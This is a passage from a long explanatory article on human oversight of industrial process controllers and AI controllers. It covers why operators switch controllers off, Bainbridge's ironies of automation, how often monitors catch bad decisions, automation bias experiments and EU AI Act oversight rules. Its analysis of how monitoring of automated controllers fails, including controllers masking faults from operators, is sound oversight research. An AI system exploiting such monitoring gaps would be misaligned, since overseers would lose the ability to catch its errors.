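- 25 per cent keep working but deliver less than they did at first;
- 10 per cent, with good support and monitoring, deliver more.

The article does not explain where these shares come from, and its second part was to present software for monitoring controllers, which was a reason to stress failure. The shares are also hard to reconcile with the uptimes. If 65 per cent of controllers failed within about three years, an average uptime of 77 or 86 per cent seems far too high. Perhaps the surveys left out controllers that plants had abandoned, or perhaps "fail" included clamped controllers that were still switched on. The figures are useful as historical evidence that the industry already considered disuse a serious problem 20 years ago.

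Newer figures are no more reliable. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* puts the share of installed controllers that are active or optimised at less than 10 per cent "in some cases". That could describe a single company, and McKinsey sells advice on fixing the problem. The *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025), from the refining trade publication PTQ, describes advanced control as often underused or turned off when it drifts, but gives no rate. A 2010 survey of Japanese companies did have a defined group of respondents, and 33 per cent of the MPC users in it named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem, according to *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues. None of these sources gives a reliable current average, so quoting 86 per cent or 10 per cent as today's rate would be a guess.

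### When the controller deserves it

Many of the reasons for restricting a controller are sound. The most obvious is that the controller is working from bad information. At a large North American pulp and paper mill that McKinsey describes, most operators had little trust in the most important controllers and ran the mill by hand. A review showed that their distrust was justified. Nobody had ever calibrated some critical sensors, which made certain controllers useless, and several controllers had never been set up properly.

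The mill then prepared and calibrated the idle controllers, trained the operators and made clear that it expected them to use the controllers. After 12 weeks, throughput was 15 per cent higher. But the mill made these changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better controllers and how much from operators' greater willingness to use them.

The model may also be wrong or out of date, or the controller may lack a constraint that operators care about. For example, an MPC with no limit on compressor vibration can push the vibration past a level that the site's operators know to avoid. Boder recommends that, during the design, engineers ask several shift operators how they run the unit by hand, which limits they watch and what they do when they approach one.

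Operators also have good reason to take over in abnormal situations. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) drew on visits to more than five refineries and over a week of formal observation. It found that operators typically turned advanced control off when something went wrong, because the controller's assumptions no longer held. Advanced control could only be turned on or off as a whole, so operators could not keep the useful part.

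They describe a fault in which even a basic loop does harm. In a catalytic cracker, one loop controls the reactor temperature by letting in more hot catalyst when the temperature falls. Its design assumes a steady supply of combustion air. If a blower fails and half the air is lost, the temperature falls, the loop adds catalyst, and the extra catalyst lowers the temperature further. The operator's only remedy is to enter an abnormally low temperature set point so that the loop stops adding more. The plant's official procedure recommended this. An engineer who later found the set point in the records, without knowing about the blower, might easily mistake it for operator interference.

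Cautious limits can also be right. At a North American smelter, poor controls made the temperature of the slag, the molten waste from the furnace, vary a great deal, and slag that became too cold could freeze and halt the plant. McKinsey criticises the operators for setting overly conservative temperature limits, but the variation was a reason for caution. If the temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 °C, operators must aim 31 °C above the danger point to stay above it 99.9 per cent of the time. Halving the standard deviation would halve that margin, but moving the limit closer to the danger point without reducing the variation mainly adds risk.

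### When a correct move looks wrong

In other cases the controller is right and the operator doesn't see why. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where steam pressure in two groups of dryers controls the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target. With two separate control loops, the first reading returns to its target, while the second stays off target because its steam pressure has reached a limit.

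In the same disturbance, once the second steam pressure reaches its limit, an MPC lets the first fall below target to bring the second closer to its own. To an operator used to separate loops, the controller seems to have overreacted and spoiled a reading that was fine. Someone could explain this trade-off in a few minutes when there are only two variables, but with a hundred, even an engineer may need days to work out what the controller is doing.

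Operators in this position may switch the MPC off whenever it puzzles them, and possibly leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand all responsibility to the MPC and blame it for every problem in the process.

Training probably helps. Forbes's co-authors at Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, report that the controllers are used clearly better where operators take a basic course and communicate well with engineers. But plants that train their operators well may also maintain their controllers well, so training may not explain all of the improvement. Operators can miss training for ordinary reasons. Boder has met some who came back from a long break, or moved in from outside work, and found a controller they had never seen. He considers it legitimate for a shift that missed the training to switch the controller off.

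Larger controllers make both problems worse. When one part of a large controller malfunctions, operators tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the fault. Using several smaller controllers would limit how much automatic control is lost, but they would be somewhat less coordinated.

Other operators simply prefer to run the unit themselves. Boder has sometimes seen this, and compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control. Manual control has its own dangers. Krebsbach and Musliner describe what happens when an operator types 99 instead of 9 for a valve opening. Even if the operator corrects it at once, the valve has already moved, and the disturbance can last for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it is difficult for others to tell whether an operator simply prefers manual control. An operator who says "I'd rather do it myself" may have watched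 the controller fail several times and given up reporting it.

### How much of the distrust is correct?

People who build and maintain controllers often blame the controllers when operators restrict them, despite having a motive to blame the operators. Lou Ann Perry, a senior process control engineer at Chevron Phillips Chemical, treats operators as customers. In *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* (2019), Perry writes that low use is a sign that operators don't find the product useful, and that when they clamp a controller to prevent bad moves, its design or model is usually at fault. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* advises engineers looking for faulty basic loops to start with the ones that operators always keep in manual.

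Consultants such as Boder and Dhaliwal sell services in this field, so they stand to gain from the view that controllers need more maintenance. Perry's employer runs the plants, which makes her judgement more persuasive. Still, all of this evidence comes from experience rather than measurement. A proper answer would require sampling occasions when operators switched off or clamped a controller and independently checking whether it was about to do something wrong.

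The closest thing to a count of how often operators restrict controllers comes from a newer kind of system, which uses reinforcement learning to choose set points in factories that make polymer car parts. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), who all work for its vendor, Liveline Technologies, describe it in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*. The system regularly trains and scores several candidate policies, and half of the score's weight goes to a penalty for departing from the settings that people have been using. When Liveline removed the penalty in a six-month trial at one plant, operators overrode 23 per cent of the policies, although all of them had passed the tests of accuracy and process stability.

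The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23 per cent does not match any whole number of them, since three would be 20 per cent and four would be 27. Gu and colleagues also give no override rate with the penalty in place, so the size of its effect is unknown. The trial did not test whether the operators were wrong, and a policy that passes every test on past data can still produce a bad action in conditions unlike any in the records.

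Liveline's solution also has a drawback, because the penalty discourages unusual settings even when they are improvements. In the earlier example, it would count against a policy that chose 88 °C and favour one that stayed near 84 °C. The developers would be doing some of the clamping in advance, so that operators had less reason to do it themselves.

Poor displays make it harder for operators to judge a controller correctly. An operator with only a table of numbers may be unable to tell whether the controller is making a clever trade-off or using a faulty model. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied the work of MPC operators through a cognitive task analysis, which identifies what people have to notice, work out and decide to do a job. They found that the operators' displays relied on tables of numbers, and designed a decision support system for the operators.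 Almost 20 years later, Elnawawi and colleagues judged that many industrial systems still had the problems Guerlain's team had identified.

An experiment can separate the two cases, because the researchers decide when the controller is wrong. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) describes a simulated plant built at IIT Madras for such experiments. The plant has two reactors and a separator, and its product turns into an unwanted by-product if overheated. An MPC sets the target temperatures, and ordinary control loops maintain them. The operator sees a typical control room display and a table of the MPC's actions.

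The researchers can introduce disturbances and equipment failures, and the software records every keystroke, mouse movement and click. They can also track eye movements and measure brain activity. They could use this set-up to count how often people switch off an MPC that is working correctly and how often they leave a faulty one running, but the 2020 summary gives neither rate. Ranjan, Das and colleagues (2023) published a journal paper on the testbed, *A testbed for studying the interactions between human operators and advanced control systems*.

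Both rates matter because more use of a controller is not always better. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, distinguish disuse, when operators trust a controller less than its abilities warrant, from misuse, when they trust it more than its abilities warrant. A plant that raised its controller's uptime from 77 to 95 per cent by discouraging operators from switching it off could have replaced disuse with misuse.

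### Should operators be able to change the limits?

Most plants let operators change a controller's limits and drop variables that aren't critical. A few lock some of the limits, so operators can switch the controller on or off but can change only the limits they need to run the plant. Boder gives the arguments for each policy and concludes that the better choice may depend on the site and its operators.

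Locking a controller's limits prevents operators from setting them so tightly that the controller is useless. It also exposes problems, because a dissatisfied operator has to switch the controller off, and engineers then have to deal with the cause. But good operators lose the chance to think creatively about which limits matter at the moment.

The column at 84 °C allows a rough comparison between limits that operators can change and limits that are locked. If operators clamp the controller at 85 °C and nobody ever corrects it, the plant saves 1 per cent of its steam all year. If the limits are locked, operators switch the controller off, and the plant saves nothing until engineers repair it, then 4 per cent. Over a year, locking saves more steam if the repair takes less than nine months.

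That test is harder to pass than it sounds, because Dhaliwal finds that engineers responsible for advanced control often spend only 15 to 20 per cent of their time on it. Oil & Gas Journal noted that the people who install a controller often move on to new projects and leave poor documentation. If no repair is coming, a plant that locks the limits loses even the 1 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out upsets, when the ability to restrict part of a controller is most valuable. The operator who found a broken belt on an overhead cooler kept the feed steady by adjusting the control system's model. If everything had been locked, the operator would have had to let the system cut the feed or take over the whole unit by hand. Locking is therefore easier to justify for limits that affect only profit than for limits that operators use to contain a disturbance.

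The tool at the Slovak refinery offers a third approach, in which operators remain free to tighten limits and engineers receive a ranked list of the ones to restore. This should work well if operators have forgotten to restore a limit after a disturbance. If they tightened it because the controller makes bad moves, they will soon tighten it again, and the engineers will need to ask them why.

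## How oversight work changes under direct control

When operators stop clamping a controller and let it run the process, they no longer approve each of its moves, but they are still responsible for them. Oversight then takes less time but is in some ways harder to do well.

### From checking recommendations to watching a controller

In advisory mode, the operator reads a recommendation, checks it against the state of the process and, if they accept it, enters the new value. Under direct control, the operator watches for rare faults, judges whether conditions are still ones in which the controller's model is reliable, and intervenes if they are not.

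| | Advisory mode | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the operator | A recommendation appears | Often nothing; the operator chooses when to look |
| What the operator judges | One proposed change | The controller's behaviour over hours or days |
| Possible decisions | Accept or refuse | Leave the controller running, restrict it or stop it |
| Action | Enter a value | Take over, or switch to a simpler controller |
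| Result of inattention | The old setting stays | The controller carries on |

Judging the controller's competence is the least familiar of these tasks. Suppose a controller learned to run a column on feed rates of 80 to 110 tonnes an hour, and today the feed is 118. It raises the temperature by 0.3 °C, then by another 0.2 °C. Each move looks harmless, and an operator checking them one at a time might accept both. But it is more important to ask whether the controller should be running the column at this feed rate at all. An operator in advisory mode should ask that too, but a screen that offers "accept" and "refuse" doesn't prompt the question.

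### How often a monitor would see a mistake

The numbers in this example are invented. At the earlier pace of one decision every five minutes, the system makes 288 decisions a day, and checking each one for two minutes takes 9.6 hours. If one decision in 5,000 is bad, a bad one occurs about every 17 days. A monitor who catches 80 per cent of the bad decisions misses one about every 87 days.

In advisory mode, operators would make 6,250 checks for each bad recommendation they caught, which is about 208 hours of work. At the earlier example's price of €2 a check, each catch would cost €12,500. That is cheap if the mistake would have ruined a tank of product, but very expensive if it would have wasted a little steam.

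Operators can't learn much from experience about how well they monitor. If four crews share the work equally, each operator is on duty for about 26,000 decisions a year, of which about five are bad. Someone who catches 80 per cent of bad decisions has a one in three chance of catching all five, and could easily conclude that they never miss any.

Under direct control, an operator might look at the controller for one minute every half hour, which takes 48 minutes a day instead of 9.6 hours. But a bad decision would stand for 15 minutes, on average, before the next look. On a column with a time constant of 10 minutes, 78 per cent of the resulting temperature change would have happened by then. A one-minute look may also catch fewer bad decisions than a two-minute check. If it catches only half of them, the operator misses one about every 35 days.

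### Why less work can be harder oversight

A good controller can mask the problem that the operator is looking for. Suppose a heat exchanger is slowly fouling, and the controller opens a steam valve by 2 percentage points a day to keep the column at 92 °C. If the valve starts half open, the temperature will look normal for 25 days, until the valve is fully open. An operator who had to enter each increase by hand would probably have noticed the repeated corrections.

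In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) described this effect as camouflage. She recommended that automatic systems also look for unusual movements in the variables they adjust. In the example, an alarm when the valve was 80 per cent open would give ten days' warning.

Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 retrospective that borrows Bainbridge's title, cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better while controlling a system manually than while monitoring an automated one. This counts against direct AI control, but it doesn't clearly favour AI recommendations. An operator who types in a recommended number is not controlling the process as those participants were, and may lose much of the same advantage.

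Automation can also improve oversight when people are busy. Bainbridge reviews a study in which manual control gave better results with a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. In a third, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Direct control may therefore improve oversight for an operator with three demanding units but worsen it for an operator with one quiet column.

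### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

Bainbridge argued that the usual division of labour, in which the machine controls and the person monitors, asks for something people can't do. Her reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better, and leave the operator to monitor the machine.
2. People cannot watch for rare events for long. In vigilance studies, even highly motivated people could not pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happened.
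3. An alarm system must therefore do the watching.
4. Somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails, but operators do not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
5. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster, considers more factors and applies its criteria more precisely. The operator can only judge, more generally, whether the decisions seem acceptable.
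6. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept.

She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The argument also counts against leaving the job to unskilled staff, who, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts it, would not know what they were looking at or for. More than three decades later, Strauch, retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems were still unresolved.

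Alarms can monitor other alarms, and Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary. If an alarm and its backup each fail once in 100 times, independently, both will fail only once in 10,000. But real failures often aren't independent. At Texas City, the level sensor was faulty and the separately wired high-level alarm also failed to sound. Alarms also cover only the conditions somebody thought to specify, and too many of them can overwhelm operators, as happened before the Toledo fire.

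The second step may not describe a real control room, either. The Texas City board operator looked after three units and had plenty to do. For an operator this busy, the main danger is being distracted from the controller by other work, and boredom matters less. The vigilance problem is most serious for a person whose only job is to watch a system that hardly ever fails.

The last two steps are the most open to challenge, because checking a decision is often easier than making it. No operator could repeat the AI controller's search in the commercial buildings, but an operator can see whether the water is too warm. A monitor also doesn't need to be better than the controller overall. The operator who found the broken cooler belt had one important piece of information that the controller lacked. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for checking that a process is safe, but about right for checking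 that the controller has found the best settings.

Even a useful monitor may raise many false objections. If an operator objects to 80 per cent of bad decisions and only 2 per cent of good ones, and one decision in 5,000 is bad, there will be about 125 mistaken objections for every correct one. A sensible operator may stop objecting after a few weeks in which nearly all their objections prove wrong.

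Bainbridge also worried about how monitoring affects the job, which she described as "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. But a preliminary study she cites found that operators of highly controllable processes had less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or automatic. Operators with more varied activities also tended to feel a stronger sense of achievement. These are only correlations, but they suggest that direct control doesn't have to make the job worse if the controller works well and operators keep a variety of other tasks.

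### When approval becomes a formality

Keeping an approval step does not guarantee that anyone checks the recommendations. Approval is a formality if the operator is no more likely to refuse a bad recommendation than a good one, and a record of acceptances does not show whether this is the case.

Approval times give some evidence of whether operators check recommendations before accepting them. If a careful check takes two minutes and the operator usually clicks after five seconds, most approvals can't include such a check. But an expert already watching the column might need only five seconds. A more direct test is to insert bad recommendations and count how many the operator refuses. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. A simulator avoids that problem, although people may be more careful when they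 know it's a test.

People appear to check advice less as it gets better. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants detected conflicts between aircraft with an aid that was right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Compared with working alone, they were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they overcame wrong advice, they took longer to give the correct answer than they did without the aid.

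The analysis used an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold and the person responds. The model can estimate whether advice only influences how people assess the aircraft or counts as evidence itself. The less reliable aid's advice mostly just influenced how participants assessed the aircraft. When the aid was more reliable, participants accumulated evidence directly from its advice, so the aid came closer to triggering the response. Participants who trusted the aid more tended to draw more evidence directly from its advice.

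Relying on an accurate aid in this way can be reasonable. Suppose a person is right 90 per cent of the time when working alone, 97 per cent when the aid is right and 70 per cent when it is wrong. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the person will be right about 96 per cent of the time overall. But the person's judgement is least reliable when the aid is wrong, which is when the approval step is supposed to help.

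An industrial adviser might be right far more often than 95 per cent of the time, so its operators may check its recommendations even less than Loft's participants did, although this extrapolates from two levels of reliability in a laboratory task. This creates a problem for plants, because operators may have stopped checking the recommendations of an adviser good enough to be considered for direct control.

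Bainbridge compared an operator who only carries out a computer's instructions to a transducer, a device that converts a signal into another form, and pointed out that the computer could activate a more reliable one. Removing a purely formal approval step therefore saves time and loses little real checking. It does remove one protection, though, because a system that needs the operator's consent can't make changes while the operator is away or busy.

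### An AI adviser in a simulated control room

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested advice from a reinforcement learning system in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the 48 volunteers were students, many of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had the AI adviser.

The adviser used a probabilistic model of the plant to diagnose the fault and recommend a range of settings, then a reinforcement learning program to pick an exact value. For example, when automatic pressure control failed on a tank, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the program picked 5.6. The screen showed the exact value only if it fell within the model's range.

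The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Fault | First action, without AI | First action, with AI | Corrective action, without AI | Corrective action, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

Participants with the adviser acted faster in every case, but the difference in time to the first action was statistically significant only for the first two faults, and the difference in time to the corrective action only for the second. Frustration fell significantly, but total workload did not.

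The adviser also seemed to reduce situation awareness, or knowing the state of the process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted each scenario with questions, and participants with the adviser scored significantly lower. But the two groups rated their own awareness about equally in a questionnaire afterwards. If both measures are right, people with the adviser understood less of what was going on without realizing it.

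*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports eye-tracking results. During critical alarms, people with the AI adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. Some relied on the AI alone, some checked it against the procedures, and some used only the procedures. The groups with and without the AI recovered the plant about equally well. The group without the AI scored higher on a combined measure of overall performance, whereas Mietkiewicz and colleagues reported the opposite.

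Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance caused the loss of awareness. But among people who had the adviser, those who followed its values more closely and acknowledged its suggestions more often tended to have higher awareness scores. Perhaps attentive people both followed the advice and understood the plant. With about 25 people and dozens of measures, some of these correlations could also be due to chance.

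The experiment can't show whether approval had become a formality, because participants never had to reject advice that stayed wrong. For two of the faults, the adviser's first suggestion didn't work, but the adviser then revised it. The experiment also had no group under direct control. Still, the results suggest that a plant can't preserve situation awareness simply by staying in advisory mode.

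### Work that moves to engineers

Direct control moves part of the oversight from control room operators to engineers. Bibby and colleagues pointed out in a 1975 paper, which Bainbridge quotes, that even highly automated systems need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. The quality of the model and its limits matters more when nobody checks individual decisions, and operators can rarely fix either during a shift.

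Keeping the model up to date is the most obvious of these jobs. In the invented example, direct control saves operators about 67 hours of checking a week. Dhaliwal estimates that engineers spend only 6 to 8 hours of a 40-hour week on advanced control. A plant could double or triple that and still save far more time than it added. But the control room gets the savings while the engineering department gets the extra work, so managers may take the savings without providing the engineering time for upkeep.

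Engineers also have to detect drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the plant changes. One method is to record the difference between each predicted temperature and the measured one, then watch the average. If single errors have a standard deviation σ and are independent, the average of n errors has a standard error of:

σ / √n

Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and fouling shifts their average by 0.3 °C. An operator would not notice this shift in a single prediction. Over 100 decisions, which take a little more than eight hours, the standard error of the average is 0.05 °C, one-sixth of the shift. In practice, successive errors are correlated, so the test needs more data, but software can still detect a drift that no operator would notice by watching the screen.

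However, engineers can't tell the cause from the average alone. The exchanger may be fouling, the feed may have changed, or a temperature sensor may be faulty. If the sensor is faulty and engineers respond by retraining the model, they will train it on wrong readings. An operator who knows that the sensor was recently replaced could prevent this, so engineers still need operators' knowledge even when operators no longer approve each move.

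Somebody must also approve changes to the controller. In advisory mode, operators can refuse a new version's first strange recommendation. Under direct control, an engineer who approves a version that runs for three months has in effect approved about 26,000 decisions. If the new version makes a bad decision once in 1,000 times instead of once in 5,000, the plant will have about nine bad decisions in the first month instead of two. Spread over four crews, that is about two each, and the crews may not notice anything unusual unless somebody collects and counts the cases from all four.

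### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal requirements for human oversight, but they apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

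- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The Act mentions automation bias particularly in connection with systems that give people information or recommendations, which fits the experimental evidence that good advice can make people check less carefully. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping, accuracy and robustness among the requirements that apply alongside Article 14's oversight requirement. Oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain after these other requirements are met, so the controller must be sound even when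 the operator is attentive.

Whether an AI controller in a plant counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's critical infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The category does not list chemical plants and refineries as such, but it might cover a power station or a large data centre.

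*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to its introductory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation do not qualify. An AI system intended only to save energy in a data centre would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category, even if it controlled the equipment directly.

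This distinction is reasonable if a separate safety system can contain the optimiser's mistakes, but less convincing if the optimiser can cause a dangerous upset that the safety system does not cover. For example, a controller that adjusts a furnace to save fuel can affect safety even if its provider did not intend it to.

The rules for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the category of uses that includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reports on the political agreement that set the new dates, lists critical infrastructure among the uses covered from December 2027. Most of the technical standards for helping companies comply are also unfinished.

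In the meantime, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security agency and several partners have issued guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises owners to understand the risks of AI and train their staff, to consider whether a process needs AI at all, to keep testing the models, and to build in oversight and plans for failure. It covers a wider range of plants than the Act's high-risk rules, but it has no legal force.

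### Can one person on shift do all this?

For a slow process with good alarms, giving one operator the authority to stop an AI controller may be enough to deal with sudden faults. Stopping the controller is harder if the operator then has to do its work. Suppose routine duties take 40 minutes of every hour, an upset adds 15, and running the column by hand would take another 20. The operator can cope with the upset while the controller is on, but stopping it would raise the total to 75 minutes of work per hour. A stop button is much more useful if a simpler automatic controller takes over, as the conventional rules did in the building trials.

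Understanding the system's limitations is also difficult for one person. An operator can know that the controller has never run at a feed rate of 118 tonnes an hour if the screen shows it, but is unlikely to detect a 0.3 °C drift in its predictions or to know what changed in last week's version. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural and lets a system's providers and users share the oversight measures, so a plant can divide the duties between operators and engineers. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

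Two people monitoring the system would probably look at the same screens and trust the same sensors, so they would often miss the same bad decisions. If each caught 80 per cent of bad decisions independently, both would miss one about every 434 days, compared with every 87 days for one person. If the second person caught only half of what the first missed, the interval would be about 174 days. An engineer who looked at different data might add more than a second operator in the same room.

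The division of duties is weakest at night, when the operator may be alone and the engineers at home. Calling for help works only if the person who answers knows the controller and the current state of the plant. Bainbridge made the same point about supervisors, who can't take over well if they haven't kept their knowledge up to date. A plant that depends on an engineer's judgement therefore needs either an engineer operators can reach at night or a rule that the controller stops when it leaves familiar conditions and nobody qualified is available.

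Managers can't easily measure whether a lone operator has enough attention to spare. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reports that no method yet reliably assesses mental workload across different workplaces. A more practical check is to simulate an upset with the usual night crew and see whether the operator notices that the controller is wrong, stops it and keeps the rest of the plant steady.

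## What happens when operators must take over

If an AI controller fails or an operator turns it off, a person or another system must take over. An operator who takes over must notice the problem, find its cause and steady the process before the disturbance does damage. Suppose that a column's product goes off specification 40 minutes after the controller fails. An operator who checks the controller every half hour notices the failure after 15 minutes on average and 30 at worst. If finding the cause takes 10 minutes and steadying the column takes another 15, the operator finishes just in time on average but 15 minutes late in the worst case. An alarm could remove most of the delay in noticing the failure. How long the other steps take depends on the operator's knowledge and manual skill, which may fade while the controller runs the process.

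### A simulated life-support plant

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested how people cope when they lose an automatic aid. The experiment used AutoCAMS 2.0, a simulator of a space capsule's life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide within range automatically, but sometimes a valve sticks or a sensor fails. The operator then has to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair.

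The researchers trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14:

- **Manual:** the students had no help.
- **Diagnosis:** an aid named the fault, and the student decided what to do.
- **Recommendation:** the aid also listed the necessary actions, and the student carried them out.
- **Execution:** the aid carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan.

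Even the execution aid could not act until the student approved. This puts it at level 5 on the ten-level scale, so no group in this experiment worked under direct control.

The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. Three of the groups had their aids for the next three blocks and worked without them in the fifth. The researchers had warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then got an extra one wrong at the end of the fourth block.

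While the aids were right, students who had one identified nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent in the manual group. The execution group did best on speed and control.

| Group | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Recommendation | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
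| Execution | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 (36%) |

As expected, oxygen stayed closer to its target when the aid also controlled the plant. The difference in identification time is more interesting because all three groups received the same diagnoses, but the execution group accepted them sooner. For the most complicated faults, students had to change something in the plant and watch the effect to check a diagnosis fully, and the execution group was more likely to skip that step.

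In the fifth block, the students had to work without the aids. All three groups identified faults faster than they had in the first block, so two hours of automatic diagnoses had not made them worse at diagnosis. The diagnosis and recommendation groups had also become considerably better at steadying the plant since the first block, but the execution group had become slightly worse at it.

Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this loss weak. The difference was statistically significant when they pooled the diagnosis and recommendation groups and compared them with the execution group. They suspect that a laboratory experiment underestimates the problem, because such effects develop over months or years in a real plant.

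The students seem to have lost practice at whatever the aid did for them. Those who carried out its recommendations by hand kept practising, which favours advisory mode. But they did so by working the plant's controls during a fault in AutoCAMS, whereas an operator who types a recommended temperature such as 94 °C into a box gets much less practice at running a column.

### Checking without noticing

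Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to find. This is automation bias, and it was about as common with advice as with automatic execution. The groups were too small to show that the risk was equal, though. With 14 students in each, the standard error of the difference between two groups is roughly:

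√(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 14) ≈ 0.19

The gap between 36 and 50 per cent is therefore less than one standard error. Only a gap of almost 40 percentage points would have been convincing.

Carelessness explains only some of the mistakes. Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down.

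In a second experiment, 88 students worked with only the execution aid. The researchers stopped the simulation right after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. Four had looked at the right readings but could not report them correctly, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. A plant's records may therefore show that an operator opened all the right displays before approving a change, even though the operator took in none of the evidence against it.

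Seeing the aid fail early made students much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure also reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still checked thoroughly after their trust had returned.

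The size of the bias varies too much between experiments for any one percentage to apply to a control room. With the same execution aid, 36 per cent of students followed the first wrong diagnosis it gave them in one experiment and 20 per cent did in the other. Two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues cite found 21 and 75 per cent.

AI could strengthen automation bias. Macnamara (2026) notes that researchers first identified the bias with simple systems that always gave the same output for the same input. AI adapts to new inputs and often imitates expert judgement, so people may be especially inclined to favour its information over a human's, even when the AI's is less accurate. This compares AI with people, so it doesn't show whether an AI adviser would mislead operators more than an older aid that was right equally often.

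### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, researchers including Onnasch, Wickens and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the AutoCAMS one, that compared different degrees of automation. They found that more automation helps while it works but makes things worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

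The experiments measured such different things that the researchers could not average the results directly. Instead, they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is +1 if every step up in automation improved the result and −1 if every step made it worse.

The AutoCAMS experiment shows how this works. Three groups with aids make three pairs. On return to manual, the execution group did worse than each of the others, and the researchers treated those two as tied because they did not differ significantly. That gives two pairs in which more automation went with a worse result, none in which it went with a better one, and one tie:

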